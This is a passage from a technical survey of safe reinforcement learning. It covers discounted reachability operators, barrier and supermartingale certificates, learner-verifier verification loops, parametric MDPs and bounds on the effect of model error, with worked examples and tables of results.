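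As γ approaches 1, both versions approach the true value, so many programs raise γ during training. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) used the operator of Fisac and colleagues to train one safety controller for several two-armed robots. In tests, the controller reduced collisions on a robot it had not been trained on.

### Looking further ahead

Raising γ makes the value more accurate but weakens the contraction. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects for a fixed policy. The method draws a random number of steps n, with mean 1/(1 − λ), and takes the worst margin observed over them. With probability δⁿ it also includes the estimated value of the state reached after those steps; otherwise it ignores everything later. Any δ below 1 gives a contraction, and the value becomes exact as λ approaches 1.

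With λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.9, the doomed state in the example has the value 1 − 1.65 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.15 × 0.9ⁿ. This value is positive from n = 50, so the state still wrongly looks safe, starting at about the same distance as under the older operator with γ = 0.99. But each update shrinks the remaining error by a factor of at least 12, compared with 1% under the older operator, and needs about 100 recorded steps on average.

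Chen and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, in tasks that involved balancing and avoiding moving obstacles. The method identified the edge of the safe set and estimated margins more accurately than one-step methods, including the older operator with γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99. The reference labels were estimates, because they relied on the assumption that a robot safe at the end of a recording would stay safe.

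### Operators that keep the sign

Another remedy is to discount the future value without mixing in the present margin:

V(s) = min{h(s), γ max_a V(s′)}.

Multiplying by γ never changes a sign, so the doomed state now has value −0.5γⁿ, which is negative for every n. With γ = 0.9, the versions compare as follows:

| Steps until failure | True value | Fisac and colleagues | Sign-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
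| 1 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.016 | −0.328 |
| 20 | −0.5 | 0.818 | −0.061 |
| 50 | −0.5 | 0.992 | −0.003 |
| never | 1 | 1 | 0 |

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that this kind of operator is a contraction and that its fixed point is the unique solution of a discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The proof assumes known, smooth dynamics that do not change over time, a bounded margin and no disturbance.

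They present the combination of contraction and correct sign as new, but it has precedents. Ganai and colleagues list a recursion of the same form by Akametalu and colleagues, for costs that are 0 in safe states. *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a contracting operator that recovers the exact reach-avoid set, even against a worst-case disturbance. The newer contribution is the proof that the recursion and the differential equation have the same solution.

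*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets the correct sign from a running cost, which adds up over time like ordinary reward. For example, when the cost is negative inside an open target set and 0 outside, the total cost is negative if and only if a continuous trajectory enters the target.

For the last row of the table, El-Hajj and colleagues define the target by h < 0 and give two tests for whether the system can reach it, V ≤ 0 in one passage and V < 0 in a later proposition. With a finite deadline, the two differ only for trajectories that touch the edge of the target without entering it. Without a deadline, a trajectory that never meets the target scores 0, because its positive margins are multiplied by ever smaller factors. Every state would then pass the test V ≤ 0, even if it cannot reach the target, so only V < 0 works.

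When the target is a failure set, every safe state therefore has value exactly 0, and doomed states have negative values that approach 0 as failure gets further away. With γ = 0.9, a doomed state 38 steps from failure has a value within 0.01 of 0, so a network with an error of 0.01 may not distinguish it from a safe one. Approximation can thus reintroduce the sign error that the equation itself no longer produces.

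El-Hajj and colleagues tested the operator on two small systems, a point mass steered towards a target and a car with limited steering that has to avoid a disc. In both, the learned values were close to a reference solution. Only the car example tests the sign of the value, since the point mass can reach its target from everywhere. The boundary of the car's learned safe set matched that of the undiscounted solution well. The systems have two and three state variables, few enough to solve on a grid, so the results do not show how the method performs on systems too large for a grid.

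### A common form for finite-time tasks

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability has separate equations for five standard tasks with a deadline:

- be in a given set at the final time,
- reach a target by then,
- stay within constraints until then,
- be in the set at the final time and respect the constraints until then,
- reach the target and respect the constraints until arrival.

*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) combines the standard reachability tasks into one, called generalized reach-avoid. The system succeeds if it reaches the target by the deadline or is in the terminal set at the deadline, provided it respects the constraints until then. Each standard task is a special case. For example, removing the target and letting the terminal set contain every permitted state gives the task of respecting the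 constraints until the deadline.

Solving the two halves separately and taking the better value would not work. Hirsch and colleagues show this with a position x that changes at speed u + d, where the controller picks u between 0 and 1 and the disturbance picks d between −1 and 1. The system starts at −2 and runs for four seconds. It succeeds if it enters the interval from −1 to 1 or ends below 1. A constant disturbance of −1 keeps it out of the interval, and a constant disturbance of 1 takes it to at least 2 by the end. The disturbance can therefore prevent either outcome alone, but not both, because a system that ends at 1 or above must have crossed the interval.

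The value of the combined task is the unique solution of the usual reach-avoid equation with a different condition at the final time. The proof allows moving targets and obstacles. It assumes closed and bounded sets of controls and disturbances, continuous margins, and continuous dynamics that cannot carry the system to infinity in finite time.

The terminal set also allows a long task to be solved in pieces, backwards in time, with the value of the later piece as the final condition of the earlier one. Hirsch and colleagues demonstrate this on two warehouse robots. Either robot A must reach a shelf within 60 seconds or robot B must do so within 40, without a collision. They first solve A's last 20 seconds and then the first 40 seconds, when either robot may arrive. From one starting position, B is too slow to arrive in time and blocks A, so the computed controller moves B out of the way.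 In another example, a patient receives two drugs in three two-hour infusions with breaks between them. The dynamics change abruptly at each break, so the program solves one interval at a time.

In a third example, a drone in strong wind has to reach a landing pad or stay within 9 metres of an antenna for 10 seconds. From some positions it can guarantee that one of these will happen, but not which one.

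All three examples have at most four state variables. The method still uses a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the theory covers only tasks with a deadline.

### Reward and safety in one operator

A safe set does not tell a robot how to do its job. A common solution is a safety filter, which lets a task policy act freely until the value gets close to 0 and then takes over, much like a shield. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a single policy for both purposes. Their operator, for a state, action and disturbance, is

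Q = (1 − γ) min{r, h} + γ min{r + E[V(s′)], S},

where r is the reward, V(s′) is the value of Q in the next state under the best action and the worst disturbance, and S is the safety value of the learner's current policy, computed with the operator of Fisac and colleagues. S acts as a cap. An action with a high reward but a negative safety value gets a low Q, so the policy avoids it.

For safe actions, the cap should have no effect, so S has to exceed any task reward the learner could collect. Rao and colleagues multiply the margin by a factor K to achieve this. A sufficient size is

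K = (2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)m),

where R is the largest reward per step and m is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that the safe policies under consideration have at any state in the safe set. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, K is 1,010. If m is 0, no finite K guarantees an optimal policy.

Q determines the policy, the policy determines S, and S feeds back into Q. A tiny change in Q can switch the policy to another action and change S abruptly. The program therefore updates S in larger steps than Q, so that S can adjust to the changing policy. Rao and colleagues prove that Q then converges to the best reward achievable by a safe policy, if there are finitely many states, actions and disturbances and the estimates are unbiased and stay bounded. The theorem also assumes that learning eventually stays near the set of value functions whose policies are safe, so the convergence is local.

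A further assumption rules out many ordinary problems. For every action that could take the system out of the safe set, S must be clearly negative under some disturbance that could take it out. But with γ = 0.9 and the margins from the example, the sign error described above makes S positive for a mistake that leads to failure four or more steps later, and multiplying the margin by K cannot change that sign.

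In the experiments, a neural network version called JointSAC controlled simulated walking and running robots in 11 environments while a second network learned to disturb them. The table gives the average reward for four of these environments, with the average safety cost per run in brackets. The third method, PPO-Lag, penalises unsafe behaviour and adjusts the penalty during training.

| Environment | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lag |
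|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0) | 1,074 (0.97) |
| Walker2d | 2,870 (0) | 973 (0) | 3,963 (0.25) |
| HalfCheetah with speed limit | 1,783 (0) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) |
| Walker2d with speed limit | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 1,583 (1.56) |

JointSAC earned more reward than the safety filter in 10 of the 11 environments, and its average cost never exceeded 0.03. This is strong evidence that it works well in practice, but not a proof of safety. Each trained policy ran 300 times, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 200. The disturbance also came from the second network, which may not have learned to produce the worst case.

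### From a table to a trained network

The convergence proofs apply to a table with a separate entry for every state, whereas a neural network cannot change its output in one state without affecting others. Each training step applies the operator and then fits the network to the results, and the combination need not be a contraction. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether their trained network converges. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation breaks their strict safety guarantee.

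A trained network can still be checked with much the same error bound used to decide when to stop value iteration under discounting. With γ = 0.99, if applying the operator once changes the network's value by at most 0.001 in every state, the network is within 0.1 of the fixed point. Training does not establish such a bound because it measures the average squared change over sampled states instead of the largest change over all states.

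Even a proven bound on the network's error may not prove safety. For the operator of Fisac and colleagues, the fixed point itself can be wrong. For the sign-preserving operator without a deadline, safe states have value exactly 0. An error bound of 0.001 can then prove that a state is doomed, if the network's value there is below −0.001, but in practice it cannot prove that a state is safe, because the true value could still be slightly negative. With a deadline, safe states can have positive values, and a small enough error bound can prove them safe. Methods based on barrier functions avoid this problem by testing a one-step condition on the learned function itself.

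### When the dynamics are random

Worst-case analysis ignores how likely a disturbance is. If a system is safe against every disturbance in a set, its crash probability is 0 for any distribution over that set. If it is not, an engineer cannot tell from the analysis whether the crash probability is below a limit such as 0.05, because an action that crashes once in a million attempts counts as unsafe, just like one that crashes every time. If the noise is unbounded, as with a normal distribution, the safe set may be empty.

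Suppose that, in the three-state robot example, an opponent picks the outcome of each action from those with positive probability. "Fast" is then unsafe, because the opponent picks the crash. "Slow" is safe, but the opponent can keep the robot in "start" forever, so no policy is guaranteed to reach the goal. In the original MDP, however, "always slow" reaches the goal almost surely.

Averaging over next states in the recursion, as in min{h(s), max_a E[V(s′)]}, does not give a probability either. Let the margin be 1 in "start" and "goal" and −0.5 in "crash". Going fast then has the value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85, which is positive despite the 10% crash rate. The safety value of Rao and colleagues contains such an average, so their theorem does not cover the robot with these margins. The theorem would require a margin below about −9 in "crash".

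This average can differ from the expected lowest margin. Suppose a state has margin 1 and leads with equal probability to a state where the margin stays at 3 or to one where it stays at −0.5. The lowest margin is 1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so its expected value is 0.25, whereas the recursion gives min{1, 1.25} = 1.

Ganai and colleagues describe a version that does give a probability. It replaces the margin with a cost of 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere:

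φ(s) = max{cost(s), min_a E[φ(s′)]}.

The least solution is the minimum probability of ever failing, as in a finite MDP. With this cost, both discounting methods give the same equation, and the discounted value is below the true failure probability whenever failure is possible but not immediate. The cost is also 0 both for trajectories that narrowly avoid failure and for those that stay far from it, so a learner has to experience failures before it can estimate their probability.

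## Certificates: functions that prove a policy safe

A learned safety value with an unknown error can still prove a policy safe if it satisfies certain one-step conditions in every state. A function that satisfies such conditions is called a certificate, and it is valid whether it comes from an engineer, a solver or a training run.

### Barrier functions

For systems without randomness, the standard safety certificate is the barrier function. Fix the policy, and let s′ be the state that follows s. A function b is a barrier function if

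1. b(s) ≥ 0 in every initial state,
2. b(s) < 0 in every unsafe state,
3. b(s′) ≥ 0 whenever b(s) ≥ 0.

The proof of safety is by induction. Condition 1 gives b ≥ 0 at the start, and condition 3 ensures that b stays nonnegative at each step. The trajectory therefore never enters an unsafe state, by condition 2. If the system is subject to a bounded disturbance, condition 3 must hold for every disturbance in the allowed range.

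The cart from the closed-loop example moves from x to 0.5x, starts within ±1 and has to stay within ±2. The function b(x) = 1 − x² is a barrier function for it, since x² ≤ 1 implies 0.25x² ≤ 1. The cart therefore stays within ±1 and is safe for all time. The set where b ≥ 0 has to be one that the system never leaves, but it can be smaller than the largest safe set, which Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is used to find.

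### Bounding the probability of failure

When transitions are random, condition 3 would have to hold for every possible outcome, which rules out any system that can fail at all. Probabilistic certificates use the average outcome instead. Let W be a function on states such that

1. W(s) ≥ 0 in every state,
2. W(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state,
3. E[W(s′)] ≤ W(s) in every other state.

Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s₀ is at most W(s₀).

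To prove this, let Wₜ be the value of W after t steps, held fixed from the first unsafe state onward. By condition 3, the expected value of Wₜ never rises as t increases, so it is at most W(s₀). Wₜ is at least 1 on trajectories that have reached an unsafe state by step t and at least 0 on the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of failing within t steps. That probability is therefore at most W(s₀). This holds for every t, so the probability of ever failing is also at most W(s₀).

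Suppose the cart's steering reverses with probability 0.2 at each step, so that x becomes 1.5x instead of 0.5x. The function W(x) = |x|/2 is at least 1 outside ±2, and its expected value is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7 at each step. A cart that starts at 1 therefore ever goes beyond ±2 with probability at most 0.5. The square and cube of W also meet the conditions and lower the bound to 0.25 and 0.125. The fourth power fails because its expected value grows by about 6% per step. The true probability is about 0.043.

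The shape of W thus determines how tight the bound is, which is a reason to use neural networks. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares neural certificates with linear ones on existing benchmarks. When training used the system's equations, the neural certificates' bounds were tighter or comparable in every case.

Conditions 2 and 3 are the test for upper bounds on reachability probabilities in a finite MDP, except that an integral replaces the sum over next states. For a fixed policy, let Φ be the Bellman operator for reachability, so that Φ(W) is 1 in unsafe states and E[W(s′)] elsewhere. Together, the conditions are equivalent to Φ(W) ≤ W.

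For infinite state spaces, Abate, Edwards and colleagues use Kleene's fixed-point theorem, which requires only limits of increasing sequences. The Knaster–Tarski theorem does not apply directly because it requires a least upper bound for every collection of functions. The upper bound of uncountably many measurable functions may not be measurable, in which case its expected value is undefined. Applying Φ to the zero function t + 1 times gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state within t steps. Since W is at least 0 and Φ is monotone, neither these probabilities nor their limit exceeds W.

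### Reaching a goal without failing first

Reach-avoid supermartingales require progress as well as safety. For a target set T and a required probability p below 1, the conditions are

1. W(s) ≥ 0 in every state,
2. W(s) ≤ 1 in every initial state,
3. W(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state,
4. for some fixed ε > 0, E[W(s′)] ≤ W(s) − ε in every state outside T where W(s) < 1/(1 − p).

*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) explains why these conditions guarantee that the system reaches T, without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. If we stop the run when it reaches T or when W reaches 1/(1 − p), the second outcome has probability at most 1 − p, by the previous argument with W rescaled. Until the run stops, W falls by at least ε per step in expectation. Since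 W starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative, the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε, so the run stops with probability 1. It therefore stops in T with probability at least p.

The loss of ε per step serves the same purpose as the ranking function in lower bounds for finite MDPs. If ε could be 0, the policy "always wait" would pass with W(start) = 1.

For "always fast", let W be 1 in "start", 0 in "goal" and 1/(1 − p) in "crash". The expected value of W after one step from "start" is then 0.1/(1 − p), which is below 1 for every p below 0.9. At p = 0.9 it is exactly 1, so W does not fall in expectation, and no other choice of W helps. The certificate can prove every threshold below 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, although the policy meets it.

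Two older certificates are special cases of this one. If there are no unsafe states and p = 1, it is a ranking supermartingale, which proves that the system reaches T almost surely. If there is no target and ε may be 0, it is a stochastic barrier function, which is the failure bound above, rescaled.

### Certificates for temporal logic

Requirements about repeated events need another kind of certificate. A Streett pair (A, B) consists of two sets of states and requires any trajectory that visits A infinitely often to visit B infinitely often too. Deterministic automata that require every pair in a list to hold can recognise every omega-regular property, as Rabin automata can.

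In their paper on value functions as certificates, Abate and colleagues define a Streett supermartingale for a pair (A, B) by a set of states I, a function W on I and a number ε > 0 such that

1. the initial state is in I with probability 1,
2. from every state in I, the next state is in I with probability 1,
3. W(s) ≥ 0 in every state of I,
4. E[W(s′)] ≤ W(s) − ε in states of I that are in A but not in B,
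5. E[W(s′)] ≤ W(s) in states of I that are in neither A nor B.

No condition applies to W in states of B, so W can jump to any finite value after a visit to B. Between visits to B, each visit to A lowers W by at least ε in expectation. The expected number of visits to A from a state s before the next visit to B is therefore at most W(s)/ε, which is finite. A trajectory that stops visiting B thus almost surely stops visiting A too, which satisfies the pair.

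To check an LTL formula, a verifier applies these conditions to the product of the MDP and the automaton, with one certificate for each pair. These certificates can only prove that the formula holds with probability 1, so none exists for a policy that satisfies it with probability 0.999999.

### Almost-sure safety in continuous time

In continuous time, induction over steps can fail, as it did for a widely used rule for barrier functions. The rule requires a controller to keep the expected rate of change of b at or above −b wherever b is positive. This is sound without noise, because b shrinks at most exponentially and never reaches 0. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) wrongly claimed that the rule also guarantees safety with probability 1 when there is noise, and at least five later papers relied on that claim.

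The claim is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a counterexample using Brownian motion, a continuous random walk without drift. For b(x) = x, the expected rate of change is 0, which is at least −x whenever x is positive, so the rule is satisfied. But a process that starts at 1 becomes negative within one unit of time with probability 0.32, and eventually does so with probability 1.

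The faulty proof divides time at the moments when b crosses a small level and uses induction to go from one crossing to the next. Once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any length of time, however short. All the crossing times therefore coincide, and the induction never gets past that moment.

A second construction from the same paper is correct. It uses a function such as 1/b, which tends to infinity at the edge of the safe set, and limits its expected growth. So and colleagues could not complete the original proof for this case, so they gave a new one. The probability that 1/b exceeds a level K within a fixed time tends to 0 as K grows, so 1/b almost surely never becomes infinite. In terms of b, the corrected condition is

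μ − σ²/b ≥ −b² α(b),

where μ is the expected rate of change of b, σ is the strength of the noise in b, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

If the noise does not vanish at the edge, σ²/b grows without limit there, so the controller has to push back harder and harder as the system gets closer. The force must also grow fast enough. The system can still reach the edge if μ/σ² grows like 1/√b, but it never does if μ/σ² equals 1/b. A real motor has limited force, so no controller that uses one can guarantee safety with probability 1 against this noise.

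A safety probability below 1 is a more realistic goal. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) proposes a barrier function that evaluates the probability of staying in the safe set. Similarly, in discrete time, the bound W(s₀) proves a failure probability of 0 only if W(s₀) = 0, in which case W must remain 0 on almost every trajectory. For such cases, *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) recommends proving safety on every trajectory with an ordinary barrier function.

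Certificates for continuous-time systems with noise also need stochastic calculus. Without noise, a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its size grows like eᵗ. With random fluctuations of the same relative strength, a typical trajectory grows only like e^(t/2), although the average still grows like eᵗ. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) therefore replaces the expected change over one step with the expected rate of change, which includes a term that depends on the noise and the curvature of W. If W starts at or below 1, is at least 10 in unsafe states and falls fast enough on average in between, the system reaches its target safely with probability at least 0.9.

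### The learner-verifier loop

Engineers used to design certificates by hand or compute them with sum-of-squares programming, an optimisation method that handles only polynomial equations and scales poorly with the number of state variables. Neural certificates avoid the restriction to polynomials. The usual procedure is a loop between a program that guesses and a program that checks:

1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
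2. Train a second network, W, on sampled states. The training loss measures how far W violates the conditions, and the last layer is built so that W cannot be negative.
3. Check the conditions in every state, not only the sampled ones.
4. If the check finds violations, add them to the samples and return to step 2.

The guarantee depends only on step 3, so the learner can use any method. The loop may never finish, but if it does, it produces a proof. In many versions, step 2 also adjusts the policy to make it easier to certify, and the proof then applies to the adjusted policy, not the original.

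Abate, Edwards and colleagues use a constraint solver for the check. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues instead divide the state space into cells and test one point in each. Their method has to bound E[W(s′)] because no general formula is known for the expected value of a neural network's output. The verifier also divides the possible noise values into cells. It uses interval bounds to find the highest value of W that each noise cell can lead to, then averages these values, weighted by the cells' probabilities.

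To extend the result from the tested point to the whole cell, the verifier uses Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant of a function limits how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L_W, L_f and L_π be the constants of the certificate, the system's equations and the policy. Moving the state by at most τ changes the action by at most L_π τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and its value under W by at most Kτ, where

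K = L_W · L_f · (1 + L_π).

It is therefore enough for the expected next value at the tested point to be more than Kτ below the smallest value of W in the cell.

### Why high probabilities need steep functions

Lipschitz constants become a problem when p is close to 1. A reach-avoid supermartingale W must rise from at most 1 in the initial states to at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe ones. If the two sets are a distance D apart, its Lipschitz constant L_W is at least (1/(1 − p) − 1)/D. A steeper W needs smaller cells, and with three state variables, making each cell a tenth as wide multiplies the number of cells by 1,000.

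Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent V = log W instead, which has to rise far less:

| Required probability p | Minimum rise of W | Minimum rise of log W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

The decrease condition becomes log E[exp V(s′)] ≤ V(s) − ε. The verifier's safety margin Kτ now applies to the logarithm, so it is a percentage of W instead of a fixed amount. A fixed margin must be large enough for the steepest part of W, even in cells where W is small and nearly flat. In one example with p = 0.9999, the change allows cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension.

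The second improvement by Badings and colleagues is a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constants. The simplest bound for a network multiplies the constants of its layers, which assumes that the worst case in every layer can occur at once. Badings and colleagues instead give each neuron a weight that reflects its effect on later layers, and they also use the fact that ReLU is the average of the identity and the absolute value. For a small network in their paper, multiplying the layer constants gives a bound of 10, while the combined method gives the exact constant, 4.

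They tested both changes using policy and certificate networks that each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The table gives average times for a pendulum. "Failed" means at least three of ten runs took more than 30 minutes.

| Method | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 721 s | failed | failed | failed |
| Better Lipschitz constants only | 108 s | 191 s | failed | failed |
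| Logarithm only | 226 s | 229 s | 216 s | 218 s |
| Both changes | 77 s | 71 s | 85 s | 137 s |

The logarithm removes most of the dependence on p, and the better constants save time at every level. With both changes, the loop certified a probability of 99.9999% on all four benchmarks with two state variables.

Larger systems were harder to certify. On one benchmark with three state variables, the loop certified 99.9999% in under eight minutes on average, but on another it reached 99.99% and not 99.9999%. With four variables, it certified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs. Neither change stops the number of cells from growing exponentially with the number of state variables.

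### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning programs already estimate a value function, and under a suitable reward this function yields a certificate. Abate and colleagues proved in May 2026 that

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is then a Streett supermartingale for the pair (A, B), where V is the value function of the policy. The theorem holds for finite, countably infinite and continuous state spaces.

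Let N be the set of states from which the policy almost surely stays outside both A and B forever, and let U contain all states in B or N. The hypotheses are

1. the initial state is in I with probability 1, and the policy almost surely never leaves I,
2. from every state in I, the policy almost surely reaches U,
3. there is a single number H such that, from every state of I in A but not in B, the expected number of steps to reach U is at most H,
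4. the reward is 1 for each step taken from a state in U and 0 for every other step.

V is at most 1/(1 − γ), the value of earning 1 at every step, so W is never negative. Outside U the reward is 0, so V(s) = γE[V(s′)]. The expected value of V therefore rises by (1 − γ)E[V(s′)] in one step, and the expected value of W falls by the same amount. This amount is positive by hypothesis 2, and in A but outside B it is at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ by hypothesis 3. This lower bound serves as ε. In N the policy earns 1 at every step forever, so W stays at 0.

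For the robot, let A contain every state and let B contain only "goal", so the pair requires infinitely many visits to the goal. N is then empty, and the reward depends only on the target. With γ = 0.9, the value of "goal" is 10. Under "always slow", the value of "start" satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8V + 0.2 × 10), which gives V = 6.43 and W = 3.57.

| Policy | State | W | Expected next W | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
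| always slow | start | 3.57 | 2.86 | passes, falls by 0.71 |
| always fast | start | 1.9 | 1 | passes, falls by 0.9 |
| always fast | crash | 10 | 10 | fails |
| always wait | start | 10 | 10 | fails |

"Always fast" passes the certificate test in "start" and has a higher discounted value there than "always slow", 8.1 against 6.43. It fails the test overall because "crash" is reachable, so the set I has to include it, and W cannot decrease in "crash" because the robot never leaves it.

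For general Streett pairs, the first reward design requires knowing N, which depends on the policy and is usually hard to compute. A second design avoids this by giving a positive reward in B and a penalty in A outside B, and by discounting only in those states. It requires an upper bound H on the average number of times the policy passes through A before it next reaches B. The reward must also be large enough relative to the penalty, for example at least 8.4 times as large when γ = 0.99 and H = 7.

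Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20-by-20 grid with walls. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight LTL formulas, they took one policy that satisfies the formula almost surely and one that does not. The certificates passed for all eight satisfying policies and failed for the other eight. The model checker PRISM confirmed these results, and the failing policies satisfied their formulas with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.83.

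The experiment confirms the theorem but does not test the method where it would be most useful. The grid is a finite MDP with known probabilities, so PRISM can solve the problem without a certificate. Abate and colleagues computed the value functions exactly, by solving linear equations, and found the set I by listing the reachable states. In a continuous system, a network would have to approximate V, and the verifier would need I from another source.

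Approximation could make valid certificates fail. If the estimate of W is wrong by up to δ in each state, the one-step fall can appear up to 2δ smaller than it is. For the slow robot, an error of 0.35 is acceptable. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, however, the theorem guarantees a fall of only about 0.0037, while W can be as large as 100. In N, no error is acceptable, because the true W stays constant. Approximation errors cannot produce a false proof, since the verifier tests the learned function itself.

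### Which policies have a certificate

A certificate method is complete if every policy that meets the specification has a certificate. Methods that prove upper bounds on failure are complete in principle, because the true failure probability satisfies the three conditions on W. In practice, that function may be hard to represent. For the cart with unreliable steering, it jumps at certain positions, so a continuous network can bound it from above but not match it exactly.

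Streett supermartingales are not complete. Consider a random walk on the integers that moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. It almost surely visits 0 infinitely often, but the expected time between visits is infinite. If A contains all states and B contains only 0, a Streett supermartingale would bound the expected time from s to the next visit to 0 by W(s)/ε, so none exists. Abate and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kura and Unno that a Streett supermartingale exists exactly when the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite.

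Other certificates can close the gap. Abate and colleagues report that a paper presented at the LICS conference in July 2026 gives complete certificates for omega-regular properties on countably infinite state spaces. Completeness guarantees only that a certificate exists, so a training loop with a network of fixed size may still not find it.

### Certificates for a range of models

All the certificates so far assume known transition probabilities. In a parametric MDP, these probabilities can depend on unknown numbers, such as a failure rate or the friction of a floor. Mallik and Žikelić extended certificates to such models in September 2026 by making each state a pair (s, u), where u holds the parameter values and never changes. Any certificate for ordinary MDPs then becomes a function W(s, u) that must satisfy its conditions for every allowed u.

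Suppose the crash probability θ of "fast" is unknown but lies between 0.05 and 0.1. Set W(start, θ) = θ, W(crash, θ) = 1 and W(goal, θ) = 0. In "start", the expected next value is 0.8θ for "slow" and θ for both "fast" and "wait", so no action raises W in expectation. This single function proves, for every θ in the range, that no policy crashes with probability above θ.

In their own example, a position s ranges from −2 to 150 and starts between 2 and 3. While s is between 0 and 100, each step adds the chosen action (from 0 to 0.6), a parameter u₁, and a parameter u₂ times a random number drawn uniformly from −0.75 to 0.25. Otherwise the position doesn't change. With u₂ = 1, the average step is at most 0.35 + u₁, so if u₁ is at most −0.35, no action raises the position on average. The function W = (s + 2)/92 then proves that every policy reaches 90 with probability at most 5/92, or about 0.054.

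Anyone can repeat such a check by hand, and one of the paper's printed examples fails it. For u₁ between −0.25 and −0.125, Mallik and Žikelić give the function 0.011s − u₁ − 0.00002 as a safety certificate valid for every policy. A policy that always chooses the action 0.6 raises the position by at least 0.1 per step on average, so the function also rises, violating the decrease condition.

Their program searches for polynomial certificates with a constraint solver. It divides the parameter range into boxes and tries to prove for each box either that some policy reaches 90 with probability at least 0.9 or that every policy stays below 90 with probability at least 0.1. If it can prove neither, it splits the box. They ran it with a limit of 15 minutes on three variants of the example, all with position as the only state variable. With the solver MathSAT5, it classified 85% of the range in all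 three variants and 87.5% in two of them. With Z3, it reached 87.5% in only one variant, but took about half as long as MathSAT5 did on that variant.

Even when a certificate proves that some policy succeeds for every value of the parameter u in the range, that policy may choose its actions according to u. An engineer who cannot measure u may therefore be unable to run it.

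## When the model of the environment is wrong or learned from data

A parametric MDP leaves some values unspecified, but a proof about it applies to the real environment only if that environment belongs to the family the MDP describes. Most of the other methods assume one model with exact probabilities. Those probabilities come from measurements, a simulator or an engineer's judgement, and they are usually slightly wrong. The effect of this error depends mainly on whether the specification has a deadline.

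### With a deadline, errors add up

For a fixed policy, let P and P̂ be the transition probabilities of the Markov chains it induces in the real environment and in the model. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of states. It equals 1 minus their overlap, Σ_s′ min{P(s, s′), P̂(s, s′)}. Suppose this distance is at most ε in every state s, and neither chain ever leaves a failure state. A run has then failed within H steps exactly when it is in a failure state at step H.

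Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two chains still have in common. Let M_t(s) be the smaller of the two probabilities of being in s after t steps. Then

Σ_s′ M_{t+1}(s′) ≥ Σ_s M_t(s) · Σ_s′ min{P(s, s′), P̂(s, s′)} ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ_s M_t(s).

The overlap starts at 1 and loses at most a fraction ε per step, so after H steps it is at least (1 − ε)^H. The real and calculated failure probabilities therefore differ by at most

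1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

(Lobel and Parr measure the error by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.) If Storm calculates a failure probability of 0.03 over 100 steps and the limit is 0.05, the real system also meets the limit as long as ε is at most 0.0002.

Reinforcement learning has a similar result for discounted reward, the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh. For rewards between 0 and 1, its usual form bounds the error in a policy's value by γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02 this is 198, although no policy can have a value above 100. The usual proof lets the model misplace a further ε of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Counting the overlap instead, Lobel and Parr obtain

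1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is 66 in this case. No better bound is possible, because one pair of MDPs attains it: in the first, the process stays in a rewarding state forever, and in the second it leaks out with probability ε per step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how the model is trained, since a sharper analysis of the gap has nothing left to gain.

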